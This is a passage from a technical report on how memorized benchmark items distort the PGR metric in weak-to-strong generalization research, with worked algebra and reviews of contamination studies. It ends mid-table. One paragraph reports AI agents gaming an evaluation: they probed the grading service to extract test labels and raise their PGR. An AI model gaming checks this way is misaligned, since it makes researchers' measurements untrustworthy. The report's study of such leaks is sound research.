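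This only follows if the two tests differ solely in whether Qwen had seen the problems, but they also differ in other ways. MATH-500 problems are written in words and mostly have short answers, while these are bare expressions with long decimals. The reward on these problems was graded instead of 0 or 1, and the model trained on the same kind of problem it was tested on. Most importantly, the model was less sure of its answers. Wu and colleagues report that it typically gave the numbers in its ten-step answers a probability of around 0.5, much lower than for the numbers in its MATH-500 answers. Their argument about the 20% limit implies that random rewards would do little at 0.5, even if Qwen's confidence on MATH-500 came entirely from skill. *Mirage or Method?* similarly finds that odd results like these depend on whether the pretrained model is already strong at the task.

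Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025 are a closer comparison, since these are competition problems in ordinary wording, written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards clearly did better there, and the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This fits the contamination explanation, but the problems are also much harder. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the untrained model solved only 5 of the 30, so training had few good answers to reinforce.

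Random rewards can also work on new problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained snapshots of OLMo-2 from different stages of its training on grade-school arithmetic problems they generated themselves. For the snapshot from the end of the main pretraining stage, random rewards added only 4.3 points on average, while correct ones added 79.5. For a snapshot trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected data, random rewards added 26.8 points on average to a starting score of 13.5%, and four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

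Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The training can't have reinforced retrieving answers to questions the model never received, so it must have reinforced something more general.

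These gains are erratic. Of twelve snapshots from the later stage, only three gained more than 10 points on average, and one lost 11.8. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a small controlled setting, random rewards on a broad range of prompts badly damaged the model's abilities. But a few large gains on new problems show that a model can improve under random rewards without leaked answers.

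This affects how well random rewards can test for leaks. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later model in the OLMo family, reports no gains from training the base model on random rewards and treats this as a sign that the developers had removed test problems from the training data. A gain would have been harder to interpret, because Mao and colleagues got large gains on new problems with some snapshots from the same model family.

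### A score the model could already reach

Much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 may reflect math it could already do. Wu and colleagues found that the base model scored 50.6% with Qwen's official chat template, which marks up text as a conversation, and 72.2% without it. The base model had never trained on such templates. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt and started from 49.4%. Adding their gains gives 70.8% for random rewards, 73.5% for wrong labels and 78.5% for correct rewards, so only correct rewards took the model well beyond the 72.2% it scored without the template.

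Other results also suggest the starting score was too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. A commenter on the LessWrong version of their post objected that a better evaluation might raise scores before and after training by the same amount. This is a fair objection, but it applies less to the template result, because learning to cope with the template would mainly help the model where the template had lowered its performance.

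Wu and colleagues regard the return to 72.2% as a sign of recall. It also seems consistent with skill, since an unfamiliar format can make a model lose access to a skill as well as to a memorized answer.

### A habit of writing Python

Shao and colleagues' main example of an existing skill is what they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It could not run the code, so it had to predict the output. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and at most 35% of the time when they didn't. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Without any training, making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points.

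They also report that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, which would make a stored answer wrong. This is good evidence that the model can work out many such problems. But the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before when they rewarded wrong labels only in answers without Python, so code reasoning isn't the whole explanation either.

Chen and colleagues propose that the effect of random rewards depends on how strong the model already is. If n of a group of G answers are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct answers by an average of n(G − n)/G, which is all the advantage that accurate rewards would have given them. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are right. The formula may explain why random rewards disturb a strong model less, but not why they would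 improve it. Chen and colleagues did get similar gains from a stronger model based on Llama, but they note that both the model it was built from and the model that taught it show contamination on MATH-500.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct search for retrieval of memorized answers, using a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on spurious rewards. When they restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 problems they classed as leaked but didn't change on LiveMathBench. They also built a detector for prompts that seemed to trigger retrieval and weakened 50 neurons whenever it fired. This removed 19 of 128 newly correct answers on MATH-500 and none on LiveMathBench or AIME 2025. Some of the gains therefore seem to depend on parts of the network that matter less for newer problems.

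Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include problems it solved through better formatting or by using more Python. In one of their tests, the untrained model got 78% of the leaked MATH-500 problems right, which is odd because they were chosen as problems it had failed. They also treat MinervaMath as contaminated because scores on it changed so much, yet Qwen could complete almost none of its problems in Wu and colleagues' test.

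Qwen had almost certainly seen many MATH-500 problems, and recall probably contributed to its gains. But it also had skills it didn't fully show under the default prompt, and no study has cleanly separated the effects of recall and skill. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, also describes the question as open.

### From random rewards to weak labels

Whichever account is right, a model trained without any information about which answers were correct can score nearly as well as one trained on correct answers. A weak-to-strong student might likewise score well without learning anything about the subject from its weak labels. The template result also suggests that a student's scores before finetuning may understate what it can do.

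Unlike coin flips, most weak labels are usually correct, which makes it harder to attribute a student's gains to recall. The training objective also differs. The rewards only made the model's own answers more or less likely, while a weak label can pull the student toward an answer it would never have given. Coin-flip labels in yes-or-no finetuning would pull every prediction toward 0.5, making the student less confident in its original answers.

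The answer format may also matter. Qwen could write out its reasoning before answering, but the students in the 2023 experiments could only output a label, so they could not have improved by switching to a better style of written reasoning.

None of these studies measured PGR, because none had a weak supervisor. Dividing the 21.4-point gain from random rewards by the 29.1-point gain from correct ones gives 0.74. This ratio resembles a PGR, but its baseline is the model's own starting score instead of a weak supervisor's. The effect of recall on a real PGR also depends on how many test items the student and the ceiling model have each memorized.

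## How memorized items change PGR, and why the ceiling hides it

Researchers usually compute PGR on the whole test set, which mixes memorized items with clean ones. The derivation below separates what each kind contributes. It is original to this report and uses only simple algebra and the definition of PGR.

### Splitting the score

Suppose a share c of the test items are memorized and the rest are clean. Each model's overall accuracy is then a weighted average of its accuracy on the two kinds of item, with weights 1 − c and c. The gap between the ceiling and the weak supervisor is an average of the same sort:

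total gap = (1 − c) × clean gap + c × memorized gap

The student's lead over its supervisor splits in the same way. On either kind of item, that lead equals the PGR on those items times the gap on those items. Putting this into the definition of PGR gives

PGR = (1 − L) × PGR on clean items + L × PGR on memorized items

L = (c × memorized gap) / (total gap)

L, the memorized items' share of the total gap, can be much larger than c, their share of the test set. L/c equals the gap on memorized items divided by the total gap, so L exceeds c whenever the gap is wider on memorized items than on clean ones. This will often be the case, because recall raises the ceiling toward 100% on memorized items but doesn't help a supervisor that can't recall them.

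The formula is an identity that holds for any division of a test set into two groups, as long as the ceiling and the supervisor differ in accuracy on each. It represents memorization only once we add assumptions about the accuracies. The example below assumes that the supervisor recalls none of the memorized items and is as accurate on them as on the others. It also assumes that the student and the ceiling, which start from the same pretrained weights, recall the same items and always get them right. Finally, it assumes that recall has no effect on clean items, which is a simplification, since Spiesberger's duplicates raised scores on held-out items too.

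### A worked example

Suppose that on clean items the supervisor scores 0.60, the student 0.65 and the ceiling 0.80. The student has closed 0.05 of the 0.20 gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.25.

Now suppose a fifth of the test items are memorized. The student scores 0.65 on the other four fifths and 1 on the memorized fifth, or 0.72 overall. The ceiling scores 0.84, and the supervisor still scores 0.60. PGR is now 0.12/0.24 = 0.50, twice what it was, although the student is no better at working out answers.

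The gap on memorized items is 0.40, twice the gap on clean ones, so memorized items make up a third of the total gap (L = 0.08/0.24) even though they are only a fifth of the items. The student does as well as the ceiling on them, so their PGR is 1. Clean items have a PGR of 0.25 and make up the other two thirds of the gap, so the formula gives an overall PGR of (2/3)(0.25) + (1/3)(1) = 0.50.

A student can get a respectable PGR without generalizing at all. If it only matches its supervisor's accuracy of 0.60 on clean items, it scores 0.68 overall and its PGR is 0.08/0.24 = 0.33. A reader would conclude that weak supervision had recovered a third of the gap, even though the student was no more accurate than its supervisor on the questions it had to work out.

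The table gives results for other shares. The last column uses the ceiling the same model would have had if it had never seen the test items.

| Share memorized (c) | Student | Ceiling | Share of gap (L) | PGR | PGR with uncontaminated ceiling (0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.650 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.810 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 0.20 | 0.720 | 0.840 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
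| 0.50 | 0.825 | 0.900 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 0.85 | 0.948 | 0.970 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.74 |

The first few memorized items inflate PGR the most. If the test set starts clean, each additional 1% of memorized items raises PGR by about 0.015 at first. Once half the items are memorized, another 1% adds less than half as much.

### A ceiling that recalls the same answers

When half the items are memorized, the student scores 0.825. Against an uncontaminated ceiling of 0.80, its PGR would be 1.125. Most researchers would look for a mistake if a student beat a copy of itself trained on correct labels by that much. But the actual ceiling model comes from the same pretrained model, so it has memorized the same answers and scores 0.90. PGR is then 0.75, which looks like an ordinary good result.

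Overall PGR is a weighted average of PGR on the leaked items and PGR on the rest, so it lies between the two, provided the ceiling outperforms the weak supervisor on both kinds of item. If the student does no better than the ceiling on either kind, PGR can't exceed 1, however many items leaked.

An uncontaminated ceiling would make contamination easier to notice, but measuring it would require pretraining a second model without the test items, which is expensive. Even then, contamination could go unnoticed. In the example, the student's accuracy exceeds the uncontaminated ceiling of 0.80 only when more than 43% of the items are memorized. With 20% memorized, PGR would be 0.60, which is far too high but still believable.

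Contamination doesn't cancel out of PGR when the student and the ceiling share it, because recall doesn't multiply their leads by the same factor. In the example with a fifth of the items memorized, recall added 7 points to the student and 4 to the ceiling, because the student had more wrong answers to correct. Equal gains would still raise PGR, since adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 moves it toward 1. If both had gained 4 points, PGR would be 0.09/0.24, or about 0.38.

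For the contamination to cancel, the student's lead over its supervisor would have to grow by the same factor as the ceiling's. The ceiling's lead grew from 0.20 to 0.24, so the student's would have to grow from 0.05 to 0.06. The student would then need an accuracy of 0.70 on memorized items, where the ceiling gets 1. Its PGR on those items would be 0.25, the same as on clean ones. Shared contamination therefore cancels only if PGR is equal on both kinds of item. A student with perfect recall has a PGR of 1 on memorized items, so it meets this condition only if its PGR on clean items is also 1.

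A reward-modeling experiment by Burns and colleagues shows a similar effect. Before training the student on weak labels, they finetuned it on the text of the conversations it would later judge, without the human ratings. This step also improved models trained on correct labels, so they applied it to the ceiling model too. PGR still rose by roughly 10–20%. They mention that some of the conversations may have involved leakage similar in kind to pretraining leakage, because humans or stronger models could have written the responses. The gain may have nothing to do with memorized answers, but it shows that an advantage can still raise PGR when the ceiling model has it too.

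Leaks that reach only the student are easier to catch. The AI agents in the study by Wen and colleagues found a way to extract test labels from the service that graded their predictions. They submitted each of the two possible answers to an item in turn, kept everything else fixed and checked which gave the higher PGR. They did this for the five items they were least sure of. The leaked labels didn't raise the ceiling, so an agent that did this for enough items would have pushed its PGR above 1.

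Even a PGR above 1 doesn't prove there was a leak. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, asked the supervisor several variations of each question and trained the student on the half of the data where the supervisor's answers were most consistent. With Mistral-7B as the supervisor and Llama3-8B as the student, the student scored 0.900 on HellaSwag, slightly above the ceiling's 0.891. Goel and colleagues estimate that the attainable accuracy is about three points above the usual ceiling, which also suggests that a student can exceed the ceiling without a leak. A small excess is probably nothing to worry about, but a PGR of 1.125 on a gap of 20 points would be harder to explain.

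### How many items, and how reliable the recall

The example assumes that the models always recall memorized labels correctly, and it uses values of c chosen for convenience. Real values are hard to find, and the available measurements are of different quantities.

The highest figure for one of the 22 datasets comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, where ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 85.4% of OpenBookQA. Putting 0.85 into the example gives a PGR of 0.94. But the paper's scores suggest some caution, because the model did almost as well on the items it had not written out. It got 98.6% of OpenBookQA right, and 14.2 points of that came from those items, which made up 14.6% of the test set. It therefore answered about 97% of them correctly, compared with 99% of the leaked ones.

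This may be because the model memorized most of the other items too, without reciting them in the test, or because it can work out nearly all of OpenBookQA, so that its ceiling would be almost as high without the leak. In the second case, the gap would be about equally wide on both kinds of item, and L would be close to c. PGR could still be too high if a student finetuned on weak labels retained its recalled answers better than its ability to work out the rest.

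On the math benchmark GSM8K, the same model wrote out 80.1% of the test. By the same arithmetic, it answered about 92% of those problems correctly and 86% of the others, so it sometimes got problems wrong whose solutions it could recite.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, reports figures for Llama 3 8B, the model EleutherAI used as its student. Meta looked for test items that share runs of eight tokens with the pretraining data, then compared the model's score on each whole dataset with its score on the items without much overlap. Dividing this difference by the share of overlapping items gives the model's advantage on them. Meta's list includes five of the 22 datasets.

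| Dataset | Items with overlap | Whole dataset minus clean part (points) | Implied advantage on overlapping items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 96% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 17.4 |
| Social IQa | 63% | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 15.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 21% | 3.0 | 14.3 |

These shares are not values of c. BoolQ supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question, so any corpus that includes Wikipedia will overlap with it even if the questions and answers never leaked. The advantages are also hard to interpret, because items that overlap with common web text may be easier even without memorization, and Meta set the overlap threshold for each dataset at whatever value gave the largest significant difference. Still, an advantage of 15 points on more than half of PIQA would matter even if only part of it came from recall.

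Meta took this method from *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), which reports that overlap was also common in the earlier Llama 1 pretraining data. In 8 of 13 benchmarks, more than half the items on average overlapped with that data.

There is also evidence that exposure to test items often does little to raise accuracy. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) removed the items that a loose definition counted as leaked from the knowledge benchmark MMLU, and every model's accuracy rose. The paper attributes this to no model being perfect on the leaked items, but removing items raises a model's score only if the model did worse on them than on the rest. Either the method flagged many items that the models had not memorized, or the flagged items were unusually hard.

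In the controlled pretraining run of *Train Once, Answer All*, benchmark questions that appeared four times in the training data gave the model an advantage of about one percentage point, and questions that appeared 144 times gave it 19 points. An item that appears somewhere in a corpus is therefore not necessarily memorized.

Now suppose recall is imperfect, so that the student and the ceiling each use only half of their stored labels and answer the other memorized items as accurately as clean ones. The result is the same as if half as many items were memorized. With c = 0.2, PGR falls from 0.50 to 0.39, still well above the clean value of 0.25.

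### When the supervisor has memorized them too

So far only the larger model could recall test answers. If the supervisor also recalls the same items perfectly, its overall accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.68. PGR becomes (0.72 − 0.68)/(0.84 − 0.68) = 0.25, which equals the clean value. The memorized items no longer affect PGR because the models have no accuracy gap on them.

Contamination does not change PGR in this case, though it makes all three accuracies too high. This is the only such case, and it requires all three models to recall every memorized item. If the supervisor gets 0.80 on the memorized items, its overall accuracy is 0.64 and PGR is 0.08/0.20 = 0.40. The gap on memorized items is then 0.20, the same as on clean items, and L equals c. PGR is still too high, because the student closes the whole gap on memorized items and only a quarter of it on clean items. The result is the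 same whether the supervisor gets its 0.80 by recall or because those items are easy.

In the original weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor had at least seen the same material as the student. Burns and colleagues write that all their models share GPT-4's pretraining dataset. But the smallest model was trained with only a tiny fraction of the largest one's compute, and a model can't always recall an item it has seen.

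*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) gives some indirect evidence that small models recall less. The paper is about using language models to predict how long people take to read each word. To check for leakage, it reports finetuning models of different sizes on the reading passages. After the same number of updates, the larger models predicted certain words in the passages more accurately, which the paper takes as a sign that smaller models are generally less susceptible to leakage. If this carries over to benchmark answers, a supervisor from the same family as the student will recall some, but not most, of the items the student memorized, and PGR will be somewhat too high.

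The supervisor and the student may also come from different developers. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, and each model may have been trained on test items that the other was not. If the supervisor alone has memorized the answers to a fifth of the items, it scores 0.68 while the student and ceiling stay at 0.65 and 0.80. PGR is then −0.03/0.12 = −0.25. The student would appear worse than its supervisor, although it is more accurate on the remaining items.

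### When leakage lowers the score

The example assumed that the student and the ceiling recall memorized answers equally well. The student may forget more of them during finetuning, because its weak labels, unlike the ceiling's ground-truth labels, sometimes contradict the memorized answers.

Suppose the ceiling keeps its perfect recall while the student scores only 0.62 on memorized items. The student's overall accuracy is 0.644 and the ceiling's is still 0.84, so PGR is 0.044/0.24 = 0.18. Contamination now makes the result look worse than the clean value of 0.25, because PGR on the memorized items alone is 0.05 and those items account for a third of the 0.24 gap.

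A student that lost all its stored labels and answered the memorized items like any others would score 0.65 on them, and PGR would be 0.21. To score as low as 0.62, it would also have to copy more of its supervisor's mistakes on memorized items than on clean ones. Either way, PGR is too low, because answers that the student can no longer use have raised the ceiling.

Memorized items inflate PGR when the student's accuracy on them is above 0.70 and deflate it when accuracy is below that. A student reaches 0.70 if it retains just one in seven of its memorized labels and answers the rest as it would clean items. So inflation seems more likely whenever a fair amount of recall survives, and deflation requires the weak labels to erase nearly all of it.

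Two results make deflation plausible. The models that Kocyigit and Yildirim contaminated regained their advantage after finetuning on correct solutions, and a ceiling model gets similar finetuning. In the chess experiments, Burns and colleagues found that strong students with much weaker supervisors sometimes solved fewer puzzles than the same model without finetuning. Training on weak labels had removed some of those students' earlier ability, whether or not that ability involved recall. A low PGR therefore doesn't rule out a leaked test set.

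### Recall that grows with model size

One of the 2023 paper's more encouraging results is that PGR on the language datasets rises with student size. If larger students generalize better from weak labels, the method might become more useful as models improve. Another hypothesis is that larger models recall more test answers, which could produce the same trend.

Suppose four students of increasing size all have a PGR of 0.25 on clean items, but recall 0%, 5%, 20% and 50% of the test set. With the accuracies from the example, their reported PGRs would be 0.25, 0.32, 0.50 and 0.75. Reported PGR would rise steadily with scale, but the increase would not carry over to questions whose answers nobody has written down.

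The same mechanism could help explain why PGR rises with supervisor size. A better supervisor narrows the gap on clean items, so memorized items make up more of the remaining gap. If the supervisor scores 0.75 on everything and the student still closes a quarter of the clean gap, a memorized share of 20% gives a PGR of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the weaker supervisor. Larger supervisors presumably also recall more of the answers, which would reduce this effect.

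A larger student's greater ability also works against the hypothesis. It raises the ceiling on clean items, so clean items make up more of the gap. If the clean ceiling were 0.95 instead of 0.80, and clean PGR stayed at 0.25, the same 20% of memorized items would give an overall PGR of 0.42. For PGR to keep rising, recall would have to grow faster than ability.

Some studies do find that contamination helps larger models more. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes models pretrained on data that included test sentences and their translations. Contamination inflated the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model 2.5 times as much, on average, as those of the 1-billion-parameter model. The inflation reached about 30 points for the larger model and 9 for the smaller one on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* reports that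 larger Llama models gained more from each percent of contaminated items, except on one benchmark.

Other results fit less well. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the estimated gain on PIQA was 8.5 points for the 8B model, 7.9 for the 70B and 8.1 for the 405B, and the gains on HellaSwag and OpenBookQA also changed little with model size. Perhaps recall of these popular datasets already reaches its maximum at 8 billion parameters, or perhaps the gains never reflected recall and the overlapping items are easier.

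The kind and amount of training matter too. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that larger models lost their advantage more readily when they trained on much more data than is efficient for their size, though the models compared had only 34 to 93 million parameters. The purely local advantage that Kocyigit and Yildirim measured on math grew with model size after supervised finetuning but shrank after reinforcement learning. Supervised finetuning is closer to how weak-to-strong students are trained.

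The chess results are consistent with the hypothesis. Burns and colleagues explain that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but these record the moves people played, which are not always the best ones. A student that recalled a game containing a puzzle's position might therefore recall a wrong answer, which could be why PGR fell as students got larger in chess but not in the language tasks. However, the chess students also trained for five epochs without early stopping, so PGR may have fallen because the larger students overfitted to their supervisors' mistakes.

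### Gaps too small to divide by

Memorized items inflate PGR most on datasets where the clean gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor in the example scores 0.79 instead of 0.60, the clean gap is only one point. Memorizing 5% of the items then accounts for more than half of the total gap, compared with about a tenth when the supervisor scored 0.60. PGR is 0.64, although the student closes only a quarter of the clean gap.

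A narrow gap also makes PGR noisy. On a test set of 1,000 items, a gap of one point is ten items, so one more correct answer from the student raises PGR by 0.1. With a gap of 20 points, it raises PGR by 0.005.

On GSM8K, Guo and Yang report a score of 0.116 for the supervisor, Mistral-7B, and 0.126 for the ceiling, Llama3-8B. After ordinary finetuning on weak labels, the student scored 0.092. This was only 2.4 points below the supervisor, but PGR was −2.432 because the supervisor and ceiling were only 1 point apart. For the same pair of models, the supervisor outscored the ceiling on HellaSwag and on a dataset of moral judgments, so Guo and Yang treat PGR as invalid on those datasets and omit it. The supervisor could have outscored the ceiling because it had memorized more of the test or because it was better at the task.

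EleutherAI excluded the four datasets OpenBookQA and three from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. All three models scored above 0.999 on them, so the gap was less than 0.001 and PGR would have been mostly noise. Excluding them was reasonable, but it removed only the extreme cases. A dataset with a clean gap of a few points stays in the average, and a small number of memorized items can still dominate its PGR.

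EleutherAI's scores are ROC AUC values rather than accuracies. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The formula above doesn't apply exactly, because AUC compares items two at a time. If a fifth of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones are memorized, 36% of the comparisons involve at least one memorized item.

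Using AUC instead of accuracy could make the effect of recall larger. Suppose the three models have AUCs of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.80 on clean items, and recall is confident enough for the student and the ceiling to rank every pair that includes a memorized item correctly. The student's AUC is then 0.776 and the ceiling's is 0.872, which gives a PGR of 0.65. If the same clean scores were accuracies, the PGR would be 0.50. The 0.65 is an upper limit, because a student trained on soft labels will often be less confident than this in its recalled answers and will rank some of those pairs incorrectly.

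It isn't clear why the four datasets were saturated. A score above 0.999 is surprisingly high for a supervisor with half a billion parameters. Leaked items could be part of the reason, but Meta found overlap for only 21% of OpenBookQA in the data for Llama 3, far too little to account for a nearly perfect score. A better explanation might be that converting the questions to yes-or-no form left a clue to the answers. All three models would score near 1, with almost no gap between them, whether they had memorized every item or the task was easy.

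## Exact test items versus general knowledge of the subject

The formula for PGR with memorized items classifies each test item as either memorized or clean, but exposure comes in degrees. A student model's training data may include a test question with its answer, without its answer, paraphrased, or translated, or it may include only general material on the subject. Some of these help the model answer only that one question, while others also help it answer new ones.

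### One science question in six forms

The invented quiz question about which organelle makes most of a cell's ATP could reach a student in at least six forms.

| Form of exposure | What the pretraining data contains | New questions it should help with |
|---|---|---|
| Question with label | The quiz question, with "mitochondrion" marked as correct | None |
| Question without label | The quiz question and its options, with no answer key | None |
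| Paraphrase | "Where does a cell produce most of its ATP? In its mitochondria." | Other wordings of this question |
| Source passage | A textbook paragraph on how mitochondria make ATP | Other questions that the paragraph answers |
| Practice on the format | Many other multiple-choice questions with answers | Questions in the same format, on any subject |
| Knowledge of the subject | Many texts about cells and how they use energy | Questions about cells, in any format |

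The clearest case of item exposure is seeing a test question with its label. The student can store the answer to that question, but the stored answer doesn't help it with another question, such as which organelle builds proteins. Yang and colleagues' results on separate exposure suggest that seeing a question without its label helps little even on that same question, and the student still needs to know some biology to answer it.

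A close paraphrase of a test item also reveals the answer, so it counts as item exposure. A translation is an extreme case because it may share hardly any words with the original. To benefit, the student has to connect the two versions, and evidence on how well models do this is mixed.

A source passage is harder to classify as either a test item or general knowledge. Each SciQ item comes with a "support" field that explains the correct answer. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares pretraining documents with benchmark examples, and for SciQ it joins the question, answer and support text into one document. A developer who selects pretraining data this way could end up with many passages like the support text, even after removing every test question.

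A student model trained on the passage behind a test question can answer that question and any other the passage covers. It would probably do equally well on new questions written from the same passages. It might do worse on questions from other chapters of the textbook, and researchers could mistake that difference for the effect of memorized labels.

Practice on the format teaches the student how to take the test. The student may learn that exactly one option is right, or how to match an option to its letter, but it learns nothing about cells. Domain knowledge is the only form in the table that helps with new questions about cells in every format.

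### Two questions about inflation

If PGR is higher on the published test items than on fresh items of the same kind, the experiment has a measurement error, probably because the student had already seen the published items. The student then appears to generalize better than it would on unseen questions.

Domain knowledge matters when asking whether PGR on fresh items is higher than it would be if people had never written down human-level answers. If it is, the measurement may still be accurate, but it may be a poor guide to superhuman models, which people may have to supervise on questions whose answers nobody has written. Burns and colleagues' worry about pretraining leakage covers both this question and the one about exact test items, which is one reason the two are easy to confuse.

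The two effects add up. Suppose a student has a PGR of 0.50 on a published test and 0.40 on fresh questions, and an equally able student whose pretraining data contained no human-level answers would reach 0.15. Then

0.50 − 0.15 = (0.50 − 0.40) + (0.40 − 0.15)

The published score is 0.35 too high as a forecast for the second student. Item exposure accounts for 0.10 of this and the written human answers for the other 0.25. Researchers can estimate the score without item exposure, 0.40, by writing new questions. They can't directly measure the score without either effect, 0.15, because nobody has a language model that is equally good at science but has never read a human answer to a science question.

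Memorizing test items and practicing the test's format can produce the same PGR. In the earlier worked example, memorizing a fifth of the test doubled PGR to 0.50. Practice on the format could raise the student and the ceiling by as much as memorization did, but spread the gains evenly over all items. PGR would then be 0.50 on both the test and fresh items in that format, so there would be no measurement error.

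### Test items inserted into pretraining

The cleanest evidence on exposure to test items comes from *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each model, they trained a second one on the same text with test items and other material mixed in. They chose at random which items to insert and how often, from 0 to 256 times.

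Comparing inserted and left-out items within a contaminated model shows how exposure affects performance on the inserted items. Comparing the twins on left-out items shows whether exposure also affects performance on new items.

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of each inserted item raised accuracy on PopQA (trivia questions), HellaSwag and PIQA. On left-out items, the contaminated models did no better than their uncontaminated twins, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings. They did worse in a few other HellaSwag settings and on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Wei and colleagues did not insert any SciQ items, and the contaminated 1-billion-parameter models scored within one point of their twins on that test.

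WinoGrande items come in pairs with nearly the same wording and opposite answers. For example, one item might read "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the *blank* is too big," and its partner might end with "too small" instead. Wei and colleagues inserted only one item from each pair, and the contaminated models did worse on its partner than on unrelated new items. The models seem to have repeated the memorized answer on the partner, where it is wrong. A student that has memorized "mitochondrion" might similarly repeat it when asked which organelle makes a plant cell's sugar.

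Recall also failed when the format changed. Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande items as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. The models did worse on inserted items tested in the other format than on items they had never seen. For items inserted as multiple-choice questions and tested as sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

The failures in *HUBBLE* probably overstate how badly recall would fail in a weak-to-strong experiment, so they are weak evidence that converting questions to yes-or-no pairs protects such experiments from recall. The *HUBBLE* models were base models with no finetuning on the new format, whereas a weak-to-strong student trains on thousands of examples in that format before its test. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that finetuning restored an advantage that had seemed lost, though their leaked copies already used the format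 of the test.

Results were very different on ELLie, which tests whether models understand sentences that leave words out. The uncontaminated models got almost nothing right, while the contaminated ones got more than half right even among items held out of their training data. Wei and colleagues then realized that many ELLie items share a first sentence, so a held-out item was often similar to ones in the training data and not entirely new to the models.

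### Paraphrases and translations

Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU. These models scored no better than chance on the original questions, but that is not strong evidence that paraphrases don't matter, because the models could hardly do MMLU at all. They were trained on only 100 billion tokens. After that much training, the uncontaminated 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.0%, when guessing would give 25%. The same design reached 53.9% after 500 billion tokens.

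The same paraphrase models did learn facts from reworded biographies of invented people, which were also in their training data. Given all but one fact about a person, the larger paraphrase model picked the missing fact from a list of candidates 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model that had read exact copies. Given only the person's name, the paraphrase model did better than the exact-copy model, at least for biographies that appeared many times. Varied wording seems to make a fact easier to recall in new contexts, so the MMLU failure probably has more to do with multiple-choice questions than with paraphrase.

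Models that can already do a task seem to benefit from training on reworded test questions. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained two multilingual models on translated test sets until the models had memorized them, then tested the models in English. Llama 3 8B started at 63.8% on MMLU. Training on the English test raised this to 98.0%, the Spanish translation raised it to 80.6%, and the German one only to 65.3%. On the math benchmark MathQA, the French translation raised the score from 42.0% to 95.1%, nearly as much as the English original did, presumably in part because numbers look the same in both languages.

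The results on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, are closest to the SciQ case but erratic. The same model's score rose from 60.8% to 79.9% with the Italian translation but fell to 46.2% with the Korean one. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues suggest that poor translations may be the cause, since they used Llama 3 8B to translate.

They overfitted the models deliberately, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary pretraining. They also translated the whole test set, which left no held-out questions to distinguish recalling answers from practicing the subject. Practice could explain some of the gain on MMLU, but it seems unlikely to have added 53 points on MathQA. A student model could evidently recall an answer from a foreign-language quiz site, and a search for shared runs of words, like Meta's for Llama 3, would not find the leak.

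### Gains that reach unseen questions

Spiesberger split each of three benchmarks in half, finetuned the open 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and held the other half back from training. The study then tested the model on the original questions from both halves. The duplicates were either exact or semantic. A semantic duplicate may be worded differently from the test item, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the item. The study also tested each model on a related benchmark to see whether the gain extended beyond the benchmark it had trained on.

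The table shows, for each benchmark, the change in accuracy in percentage points for exact copies and for one type of semantic duplicate. MuSR consists of reasoning problems written as short stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles.

| Finetuning data | Half with duplicates | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 (TrueDetective) |
| MuSR, semantic | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 (TrueDetective) |
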